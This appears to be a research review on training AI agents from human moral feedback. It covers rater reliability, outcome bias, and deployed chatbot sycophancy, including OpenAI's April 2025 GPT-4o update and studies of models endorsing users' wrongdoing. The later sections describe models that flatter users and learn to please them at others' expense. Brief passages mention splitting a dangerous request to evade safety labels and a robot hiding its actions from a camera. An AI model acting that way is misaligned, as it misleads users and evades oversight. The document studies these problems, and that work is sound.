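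In the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) proposes that a moral judge name the reason an agent should have acted on. In the running example, a robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may be in its way, and others may have fallen into the river, where they will drown without help. If the robot ignores someone in the water, the judge tells it that it had a reason to rescue that person. The robot then adds a rule to its theory of reasons that if someone is in the water, there is a duty to rescue them. In the same way, it can learn that if someone is on the bridge, it has a duty not to push them.

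These are default rules, which apply unless they conflict with a more important rule. If the robot can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone off the bridge, it needs to know which duty comes first, and the judge can teach it this by commenting on what it did.

The robot also carries out the two duties in different ways. The prohibition on pushing filters the robot's actions, a technique called shielding. The duty to rescue requires a series of actions that the robot has to learn, so Dargasz trains rescuing as a separate task that temporarily replaces the delivery. A robot could satisfy a harmlessness label by doing nothing while someone drowns, and the separate rescue task avoids this weakness.

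In initial tests, the robot learned its duties from the judge's feedback and acted on them. The judge was again a program applying fixed rules. A human judge might give a reason the robot cannot perceive, or might feel sure that an action was wrong without being able to explain why.

| Source | Who supplied the second signal | How it affects the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alkoby and colleagues | A program with a policy that a person had taught | Filter |
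| Dai and colleagues | 70 crowdworkers | Penalty that adjusts during training |
| Wu and Lin | Simulated people | Bonus or penalty |
| Al Nahian and colleagues | A classifier that had learned from a comic | Changes the reward or the chance of each action |
| Dargasz | A program with fixed moral rules | Filter for prohibitions, separate task for duties to act |

Only the crowdworkers gave acceptability feedback as people would have to give it in practice, and they judged text.

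### Degrees of wrongness

A binary label marks brushing against someone's sleeve and knocking that person down as equally unacceptable. Alkoby and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that killing someone is worse than stealing a dollar. Severity does not matter if the filter works perfectly and an acceptable option exists, because the agent then avoids both offences, but it matters when the filter's predictions are uncertain. A one in ten chance of touching a sleeve is probably worth taking, and a one in ten chance of injuring someone is not, but a model of $H_s$ gives both actions the same 10 per cent risk.

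They also matter when the stakes of the task change. If the robot is carrying a defibrillator to someone whose heart has stopped, most people would want it to push through the queue. A penalty allows this, since saving a life is worth far more than 5 points. A filter allows it only if the trainer labels pushing as permissible in that situation, and she has to think of such exceptions one by one.

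Graded costs cause their own problem when a method limits only the average. If 19 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +19, the average is 0, which meets the limit. A chatbot could therefore stay within the limit while giving one set of instructions for poisoning somebody, as long as it also gave 19 harmless recipes.

### When every option is wrong

If the queue closes behind the robot, any step means shoving someone, and standing still blocks a fire exit. STAR's filter then rejects every action. The framework has no rule for this case because Alkoby and colleagues assumed it would not arise. To handle it, the agent would need to know which action is least wrong.

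For a chatbot, refusing to answer seems to fill this gap. Similarly, the method with the safety test can return "No Solution Found", which Chittepu and colleagues define as safe. This definition works mathematically, but it leaves open what a developer should do next. The developer may go back to the original model, and the original model in the study by Dai and colleagues gave harmful answers to more than half of the test questions.

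Dargasz resolves conflicts between duties by ranking them, so someone has to supply the ranking. According to the thesis, pushing one person off the bridge to save another from drowning is arguably sound reasoning if rescue ranks higher. Many people would disagree, particularly as the person the robot pushes may drown too. A fixed ranking also ignores probabilities, so it would give the same answer whether the rescue is almost certain to succeed or to fail. For future work, Dargasz suggests ranking reasons by expected outcomes, which the judge or the robot would have to forecast.

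### Wrongs that come later

A permissible action can lead to a situation in which no permissible action remains. Suppose the robot enters an empty side corridor that will fill with people behind it. Entering harms no one, so a filter that checks each action separately allows it, but one step later the robot has to shove someone to get out.

Constrained reinforcement learning can prevent this by adding up costs over time, as ordinary reinforcement learning does with rewards. The agent has to keep

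$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

below a limit, where $c$ is the cost of each action. If shoving costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, entering the side corridor has an expected cost of 0.9, and the robot can stay out. The trainer only has to recognise a shove when she sees one.

This works if her labels describe single actions. If she marks the step into the side corridor as unacceptable because she knows where it leads, the sum becomes 1 + 0.9 and counts the same shove twice. As with ratings of effectiveness, an acceptability label might cover only the action or also its later consequences, and neither STAR nor Safe RLHF tests which people mean. STAR assumes foresight only in feedback on effectiveness. Its social codes in the Tetris experiment compare the board just before and just after a move, so they permit a move that leaves a teammate with only bad options on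 the next turn.

Adding up costs also fails when the later harm does not come from a labelled action. If the robot leaves a parcel in front of a fire exit and a fire starts that night, the trainer has no later step to mark. If the robot first moves a screen in front of the camera, as in the example of a robot that hides its pushing, the trainer does not see the push and enters no cost.

Safe RLHF treats each answer as a complete episode, so its sum of costs has only one term. A user who splits a dangerous request into five harmless-looking questions may get five answers that are each rated safe. Dai and colleagues mention multi-turn conversations as future work.

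The crowdworkers had to look ahead even when judging a single answer. Whether instructions for picking a lock pose a risk depends on who reads them and what that person does afterwards, so the safety label is in this respect foresight feedback about strangers. Pandit and colleagues simplify the forecast by telling their annotators to mark any answer with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user seems to intend. Users with a legitimate reason to ask, such as a locksmith's apprentice, would then be refused too.

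## Studies of the reliability of moral judgements

A robot that learns from acceptability labels needs reliable answers from people. Suppose a trainer says on Monday that the robot may push through a queue to deliver urgent medicine, but on Thursday, given the same facts, says it may not. Asking her a few more times may show what she usually thinks. If she always says yes and a colleague always says no, asking again won't resolve the disagreement, and someone has to decide whose answer the robot follows. If both always say no but the designers' rule allows it, the labels are consistent, and the question is whether the robot should follow the raters or the rule.

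### Asking the same person again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, three meant to be easy and three meant to divide people. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the patients' positions on the screen to make these pairs harder to recognise.

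The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. The patients they compared in the first study differed in expected extra life, child dependants, drinking and serious crimes. Those in the second differed in extra years of life, elderly dependants, waiting time, ability to work and obesity. Each pair that returned in the second study appeared twice per session.

A person's stability on a pair is the share of times she chose the patient she favoured more often, so it is always at least 50 per cent. In the second study, average stability was at least 99 per cent on the easy pairs and between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent on the divisive ones. Only 5 of the 52 people made the same choice every time on all six pairs. In the first study, only one pair divided people as much as the researchers had intended, and stability on it was 89.7 per cent.

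A stability of 86 per cent is lower than it sounds. If someone chooses Patient A 86 per cent of the time and each answer is independent of the last, any two of her answers have about a 24 per cent chance of conflicting (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would have an average stability of about 59 per cent, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, with times of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair. The number of differences between the patients did not matter much either, since the patients in one of the easy pairs differed in all five facts.

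People changed their answers mostly when the two patients seemed about equally deserving to them. Boerstler's group used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each fact, and calculated a priority score for every patient from those weights. On the divisive pairs, a participant's answers were more stable when the gap between the two patients' scores was larger (a correlation of 0.43). This is partly circular, because the group included answers to the repeated pairs when estimating the weights, and giving inconsistent answers to a pair brings its two scores closer together.

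*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not return, and found the same pattern. The study was also much larger. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions, usually about two days apart. Patients differed in up to eight facts, and six pairs returned twice in every session. In one of the harder pairs, Patient A was obese and had no children, while Patient B had a normal weight and three children but drank daily and had two convictions for violent crimes.

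On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were more consistent on pairs where nearly all the facts favoured one patient. The rates may be higher among ordinary raters, because people who drop out of a long study or fail its attention checks are probably less consistent than those who remain.

### Changes in how people decide

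A person might change a few difficult answers while still weighing the facts in the same way. To test whether the weighing itself changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They also simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error. The table gives the results of the second study for one type of model.

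| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of the same person | 79.6% |
| Two sessions of a simulated person with a fixed rule | 88.6% |

The simulated people, who were perfectly consistent, reached only 88.6 per cent because 60 answers are too few to identify a rule exactly. The figure for real people was 9 percentage points lower. The researchers conclude that participants may have changed how they decided, but random variation in their answers would also make the models differ.

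Surprisingly, people agreed with themselves only about 6 points more than with one another. This comparison probably understates their consistency. The researchers compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, but compared each person with themselves using models fitted to one session each. Models fitted to less data have larger errors, which lowers their agreement.

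Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the agreement between their session models. Of these participants, 147 were in the stable half on both measures and 153 were in the unstable half on both. The stable group relied on fewer facts as the study went on. Another 55 people had unstable answers but fairly stable models, and they kept weighing many facts in much the same way.

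The 153 people who were unstable on both measures appeared to change the importance they gave to each fact. The reported correlation of 0.74 between session number and change is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Change was measured as a running total since the first session, so it can only increase, and models fitted to noisy answers would differ between sessions even if nobody changed their mind.

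People who gave unstable answers were also harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate neural network for each person, the networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but this model made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

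Part of the difference is unavoidable. If someone departs from her usual answer 15 per cent of the time, a model that predicts her usual answers perfectly will still be wrong 15 per cent of the time. A higher error rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the wrong values. The timing of the errors is more informative. In the most unstable group, models trained on a single session became less accurate as participants answered more questions after that session, and the decline was significant for three of the four sessions tested. Constant noise wouldn't cause such a decline, but participants changing their minds or getting tired would.

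### Noise or a change of mind

Suppose the trainer answers the same question about the queue twice in each of four sessions.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She changes her mind | Yes, yes | Yes, yes | No, no | No, no | 50% |
| She answers at random | Yes, no | No, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | 50% |

The stability score is the same in both cases because it ignores the order of the answers. To separate them, a researcher can compare conflicts within a session with conflicts between sessions. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that an answer departs from her view at the time, and let $c$ be the chance that her view differs between two sessions. The chances that two answers conflict are then

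$$d_{\text{within}}=2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon),\qquad d_{\text{between}}=(1-c)\,d_{\text{within}}+c\,(1-d_{\text{within}}).$$

If 10 per cent of a rater's answers are slips and she never changes her mind, her answers to a repeated question conflict 18 per cent of the time, both within and between sessions. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that her view changes between sessions, the conflict rate stays at 18 per cent within a session but rises to about 31 per cent between sessions. These figures assume that she does not remember and repeat her earlier answer, which would hide some of the noise within a session.

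A mood that lasts one session would look like a change of mind too, so researchers also have to check whether the new answer persists. Even a lasting change may not be one that an agent should follow. The people who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have wanted to finish faster. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

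Boerstler and colleagues add the possibility that a person is indifferent. Someone who regards two patients as equally deserving can choose a different one each time without being inconsistent. Each explanation calls for a different response in training:

| Why the answers vary | What would suggest it | What training should do |
|---|---|---|
| Slips or lapses of attention | Answers conflict as often within a session as between sessions | Repeat the question and use the majority answer, or use a method that tolerates wrong labels |
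| A considered change of mind | The new answer lasts, and she can explain it | Give later answers more weight and retrain the agent |
| Fatigue | She uses fewer facts late in a session and more after a rest | Rely on answers she gave when rested |
| Indifference | She calls the options equal when she has the chance | Record a tie |

Mistaking a trainer's change of mind for a slip, or the reverse, can make matters worse. If 14 per cent of her answers are slips, taking the majority of three answers lowers the error rate to about 5 per cent. But if she said yes six times, then changed her mind and said no four times, the majority answer is a view she has abandoned. Giving more weight to recent answers would fix that, but if the trainer only makes slips, the robot would follow her latest one.

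Repeating every question is also expensive, but skipping the difficult ones is a poor way to save money because, as Boerstler's group point out, close cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line. A hundred easy questions about whether the robot may knock people over for fun would produce very stable labels but wouldn't help it decide about the urgent medicine.

### Disagreement between people

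One of the divisive kidney pairs shows that pooling answers can hide what individuals think. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, and Patient B would gain 20 but had waited less time and was obese. Participants chose Patient A 52.9 per cent of the time overall, yet their average stability was 86.4 per cent. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of about 0.12 for the pooled answers, as if everyone saw almost no difference between the patients. For a single person with a stability of 86.4 per cent, the difference would be about 1.85 in favour of one patient or the other.

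Fitting a separate reward model to each person would preserve these differences, but few people will label thousands of examples. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to reduce the number by having a language model interview each person. The method works as follows:

1. The system shows the person a varied selection of an agent's behaviour, and she explains what is right or wrong with each example.
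2. The language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others that she might consider.
3. She responds to these suggestions. If they change her view, she can go back and revise her comments.
4. The system finds the example about which its prediction is least certain and asks her to judge it.
5. The language model reads the whole conversation and then judges new behaviour as it expects her to.

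In the first study, 21 people at a Canadian university judged whether an agent picking apples behaved respectfully towards other agents, each with its own orchard. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option might harm someone. After the dialogue, all participants within each study labelled the same 50 scenarios.

Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) was 0.336 for judgements about respect and 0.460 for judgements about the car. The Safe RLHF crowdworkers reached a similar level on safety (0.33). Blair and colleagues attribute the low agreement about respect to real differences in values rather than noise, and the conversations partly support this explanation. Participants used 12 criteria for respect between them, and only two participants used exactly the same set. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three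 others used seven criteria each.

However, nobody labelled the same scenario twice, so the study does not show how much of the disagreement was noise. Two people with identical views who each answered against those views 14 per cent of the time would agree on 76 per cent of scenarios. If yes and no were equally common, their agreement beyond chance would be 0.52. Some of the gap between the measured 0.336 and perfect agreement (1) is therefore probably due to individuals answering inconsistently.

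The table shows how often each kind of model matched people's labels. For respect, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives the two possible labels equal weight, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Model | Examples from each person | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 4 for respect, 6 for the car | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 4 for respect, 6 for the car | 59% | 53% |
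| Small neural network for each person | 30 | 59% | 79% |
| One small neural network for everyone | 30 | 48% | 77% |

The reflective dialogue improved accuracy by 9 points in the first study and 12 in the second, although the second gain was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Compared with the pooled network, the individual models from dialogue did 20 points better on respect but 12 points worse on the car dilemmas. The two approaches differ in more than pooling, because the individual models use a language model that was given explanations, while the pooled network is small and was given only labels.

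Comparing the two kinds of network is fairer. Individual networks did better than the pooled one on respect (59 per cent compared with 48) and about as well as it on the car dilemmas (79 compared with 77). When the networks worked from images of the dilemmas, which are harder to learn from, the pooled one did better (77 per cent compared with 67). Pooling therefore seems to help when people largely agree and the task needs a lot of data.

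Blair's group take the pooled network's failure on respect as a sign that people defined respect very differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was above chance. One person's labels therefore contained some information about another's, and a good pooled model should have done better than guessing. The small network may have been bad at learning the task.

The dialogue may also have influenced the views it was meant to record. Several participants changed their idea of respect after the system suggested new criteria, and 7 of the 21 went back to revise their comments. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so a suggestion they had adopted would have affected both the reward model and the labels used to test it. This influence is an advantage if it led people to think harder and reach views they would stand by. Researchers could check this by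 asking them to label the scenarios again a week later, as in the kidney studies.

A separate model for each person would suit a personal assistant, but a robot in a shared corridor can follow only one policy. Suppose two people value a delivery that involves pushing at +1 and a third values it at −5. The robot may push if the majority decides, but not if the values are averaged, because the average is −1. With separate models, the designer at least has to choose a rule for combining them openly, as Blair and colleagues point out. Their own reward models would support only a vote, because each one outputs yes or no and not how strongly the person feels.

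### Raters and rules

People's ratings may also lead an agent away from the rule its designer had in mind. This happened in *The Ethical Decision Head*, which trained a self-driving car to choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right when it could no longer avoid a collision. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. For each scenario, a rulebook determined the "utilitarian" answer, the action that would injure the fewest pedestrians. Two raters with no training in ethics made the comparisons for the reward model.

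With human feedback, the trained policy matched the rulebook in 42.5 per cent of tests; without it, the policy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The researchers report that the car favoured self-sacrifice over minimising casualties in about half of the scenarios, and conclude that it had faithfully learned the raters' preferences.

The experiment is too weak to support a general claim about human morality. With only two raters, it cannot distinguish a common human tendency from the habits of two individuals. The researchers kept no agreement statistics from the rounds in which people tested the rulebook, so the reliability of the standard is also unknown. If the score comes from the 40 test scenarios, it represents 17 correct answers, with an uncertainty range of roughly 29 to 58 per cent.

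Part of the result looks more like a technical failure than a moral preference. The policy trained with human feedback never swerved left, although that was the rulebook's answer in 100 of the 200 scenarios, so a car that always swerved left would have scored 50 per cent. People may well admire self-sacrifice, but they have no obvious moral reason to prefer the right side of the road to the left. The researchers also found signs that the reward model had overfitted, learning accidental features of a small set of comparisons. The reward model's scores levelled off while the policy's results, judged by the rulebook, kept getting worse.

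The researchers partly explain the raters' choices by omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting. There is good evidence for this tendency in general. For instance, *Omission bias*, a pre-registered replication with 313 participants, reproduced a well-known 1991 experiment. Omission bias could make raters prefer a car that stays on course, but it doesn't explain why they would favour self-sacrifice or why the car would swerve only to the right.

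The comparison with 90.3 per cent also says little about people. Without human feedback, the car trained on a reward that the researchers had designed for the task, so it is not surprising that it learned to follow the rule. (The two percentages may not be directly comparable either, since no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3 per cent.)

Even a perfect experiment would not settle whether the raters were wrong, because the researchers asked them which trajectory was more ethical, whereas the rulebook's labels count only injured pedestrians. A car that sacrificed its passengers to spare people on the road could therefore match the label, so it is unclear why self-sacrifice would lower the score. Most utilitarians would count passengers too, and many people would deny that only the number of injuries matters.

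If people reliably prefer something other than the rule, repeating questions or hiring more raters only makes the difference clearer. Designers can program the rule directly if they want the agent to follow it, but they should treat the difference as a finding if they want to know what people think.

### Judging a decision by its result

The evidence is much stronger for outcome bias, people's consistent tendency to rate a decision as worse when they know it turned out badly, even if the person who made it could not have foreseen the result. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, using medical cases and gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Participants rated the quality of the thinking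 behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The first experiment had only 20 participants, all students, but the bias appeared across its set of medical cases. When two cases differed only in their result, the students rated the success higher in 44 per cent of pairs and the failure higher in 9 per cent. The rest were ties, partly because many students remembered an earlier rating and repeated it. The researchers asked eight of the students whether results should count, and seven said no, although their ratings also showed the bias.

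A bad result can be good evidence of a bad decision if the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey therefore told participants the probabilities. In a later experiment, they used money and a fair roulette wheel, so the result gave no further evidence about the quality of the decision. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated that choice 15.1 when he learned that the gamble would have failed and 9.3 when he learned that it would have succeeded.

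Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people. Each person saw only one result, so they had no earlier rating to remember, and participants showed a large outcome bias. This is the only replication listed in FORRT's catalogue entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
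|---|---|---|
| The physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants thought that the result should count. The 44 who thought it should not still gave higher average ratings after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). No group rated the decision without learning the result, so the experiment cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

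Neither team measured moral blame. Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of thinking because they accept that it can make sense to punish people more for worse consequences. Aiyer and colleagues asked how responsible the decision-maker was and found higher ratings after success (6.01 out of 7) than after failure (5.51), so participants may have been giving credit rather than blame. They contrast this with an earlier study in which people held a driver more responsible for an accident when its consequences were severe. It is reasonable to expect outcomes to affect blame, but these experiments do not show by how much.

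### What evaluators should know when they judge

Outcome bias complicates hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see a simulated result before they rate an action. When they rate effectiveness, the bias may do little harm if they see enough results. Based on the physician's ratings from the replication, an operation that succeeds 92 per cent of the time would get an average of 0.92 × 1.81 + 0.08 × 0.45, or about 1.70. If the ratings after each result stayed the same, an operation that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would get about 1.27. Individual ratings would be unfair to unlucky physicians, but on average the better operation would be rated higher. Evaluators who don't know the odds would also learn something about them from the results.

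Acceptability labels are more vulnerable to luck. If a robot speeds round a blind corner with a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone each time, an evaluator who watches 50 trips has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no collision. If she judges by results, she may label the action permissible every time, and a filter trained on her labels will allow it. If a robot moves carefully and someone steps backwards into it, she may label careful driving unacceptable. The robot cannot follow a rule based on such labels, because it must act before it knows the outcome.

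One precaution would be to tell evaluators what the robot could have known, including the risks, and ask whether the action is acceptable before they see the result. They could rate the action's effectiveness afterwards. Aiyer's group cite research by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias after the researchers drew attention to the decision-maker's intentions. However, that research concerned human decisions, and a robot may have no intentions to consider.

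Hiding the result is a problem when it contains facts that the evaluator needs. If a collision shows that the corner is always crowded, she should learn this before she labels the next trip. A designer could give her the average result of many trips instead of one, so that she learns the risk without seeing who was lucky. If she is asked for two ratings, the first may also influence the second. Baron and Hershey's students often repeated ratings they remembered, and an evaluator who has just called an action acceptable may be reluctant to rate its effectiveness low.

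## Observations of deployed language models and agents

Raters in most of the studies so far had instructions, practice or at least a defined task, but chatbot users have none of these. They choose when to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, often do so before they have acted on the answer, and are not told whether to consider its consequences.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

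OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. Some score whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others score whether users like it. When these signals conflict, their weights determine what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and data freshness. In OpenAI's "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

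For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.4, while two new signals each score the honest answer at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9.

| Signals in use | Weight on the main signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Main signal and one new signal | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Main signal and both new signals | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

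A developer who tests each new signal separately finds that honesty still wins, and discovers the problem only after combining them.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not reveal the problem. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those used in the release decision measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

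The A/B test was a poor check on the model's training because OpenAI judged its results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had used as a reward in training. If users like flattery, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter them and then does well in a test that counts their ratings. The expert testers knew OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, so their doubts depended less on user ratings.

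OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

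### What one company's account can establish

OpenAI could compare the updated model with the previous version, so its account is good evidence that the update made the model more sycophantic. It is much weaker evidence about which part of the update was responsible. To isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them and measure sycophancy in both. It reported no such experiment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

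The two accounts also leave it unclear how new this feedback was. According to the first, OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, while the second describes an additional reward signal that came with the update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, but then the important change might have been how much weight OpenAI gave them.

The April update cannot explain sycophancy in general either. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and ten other models, and found that sycophancy was already widespread.

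### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng's group gave the 11 models three sets of texts and measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. For the first and third sets, GPT-4o classified the replies, and the researchers counted only those that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action.

| Texts | Number | People who endorsed the action | Models that endorsed it, on average |
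|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 86% |
| Posts on Reddit, an online forum, whose authors other users judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or irresponsible acts | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

(The researchers describe the first gap as 47 per cent, apparently meaning percentage points above the human rate.)

The first comparison is the most informative. In the second, the human rate is 0 because the researchers selected only posts whose writers the community had condemned. The models had to give a bare verdict, so random answers would have sided with the user half the time. A rate of 51 per cent therefore shows that the models are unreliable at telling people they are wrong, but it does not distinguish flattery from poor moral judgement. In the third set, the typical model took an explicit position on only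 1,432 statements, so its explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of its replies. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting led to the same conclusion.

The human comparison also depends on who gives the advice. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a letter by Meng in the journal *Science*, defends the use of strangers with no stake in the conflict on the grounds that people often see chatbots as neutral advisers. It acknowledges that close friends might answer differently and that nobody knows whether this would make the gap larger or smaller.

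### Advice that people rate highly

The group then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In another, participants talked to GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either morally acceptable or unacceptable.

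Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version in *Science* under the same title, with a third experiment in which the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. The table shows how much approving replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with disapproving replies.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply |
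|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply from an AI or supposedly from a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one. Participants trusted a supposed human adviser more than an AI, but approval from either affected them about equally.

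A user who rates such a reply highly may be leaving out a later consequence. She rates it while she feels understood, before any damage to the relationship occurs. Her rating also leaves out a moral consideration, because the person who deserves an apology is not in the conversation and cannot rate the reply. A chatbot trained on these ratings would learn to please the user at the other person's expense. The experiments measured people's ratings without training a model on them, but such ratings would clearly reward this behavior.

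Asking users a separate moral question might not help. Participants also rated how moral, truthful and considerate the AI was, and they rated the approving version higher. These questions were about the AI's character, whereas acceptability feedback would ask whether it was right to give that advice. Still, a user who has just become more convinced that she was right will find it harder to notice that the advice was unfair to somebody else.

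Users may also fail to recognise flattery. Participants described the approving and disapproving versions as objective about equally often. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user asked whether they had been wrong to tell their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed when they were not. The model replied, in neutral and somewhat academic language, that this seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

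The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral condition. The differences in the table could arise because approval makes people less willing to apologise, because disapproval makes them more willing, or both. Cheng's group found neutral replies hard to include because participants often read them as approval. The experiments also measured intentions immediately after one exchange, so they do not show whether anybody later apologised or lost a friend.

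### Repeated ratings over three weeks

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They made the neutral chatbot by having a second model remove approving language from its replies.

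People who used the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to follow the advice. They felt more understood by the chatbot from the start, and this feeling grew faster. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their contact with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group), though they did not spend less time with others. The lower satisfaction was found in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

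The favourable ratings are a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because people still preferred the sycophantic chatbot after three weeks. Nothing in the conversations had given them a reason to change their minds, so collecting ratings for longer would have rewarded the same behaviour. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easy to talk to, rather than because its advice was more useful.

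In an additional study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people talk to a chatbot about a conflict with another person. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than those who used the neutral one. The study did not measure willingness to apologise, so it does not directly contradict the findings of Cheng's group. But the result makes it more plausible that some of the effect in the group's experiments came from the disapproving replies.

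### Asking again after people have acted

If time alone does not correct a rating, seeing the outcome might. Hindsight simulation shows evaluators an imagined outcome, and Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose waiting for a real one. Their browser extension, BITE, works as follows:

1. A language model checks whether a user's conversation with a chatbot concerns one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or relationships.
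2. If it does, the extension asks the user to rate the answer for qualities such as accuracy, relevance, trustworthiness and harmfulness.
3. The extension then looks for an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, for example a hotel booking after a conversation about a trip.
4. When it finds one, it shows the user the original answer and asks whether she would now rate it differently. It also asks permission to share her browsing history from the time in between.

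The researchers tested the extension with eight people for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 of these 71 cases and rose in 8, while accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

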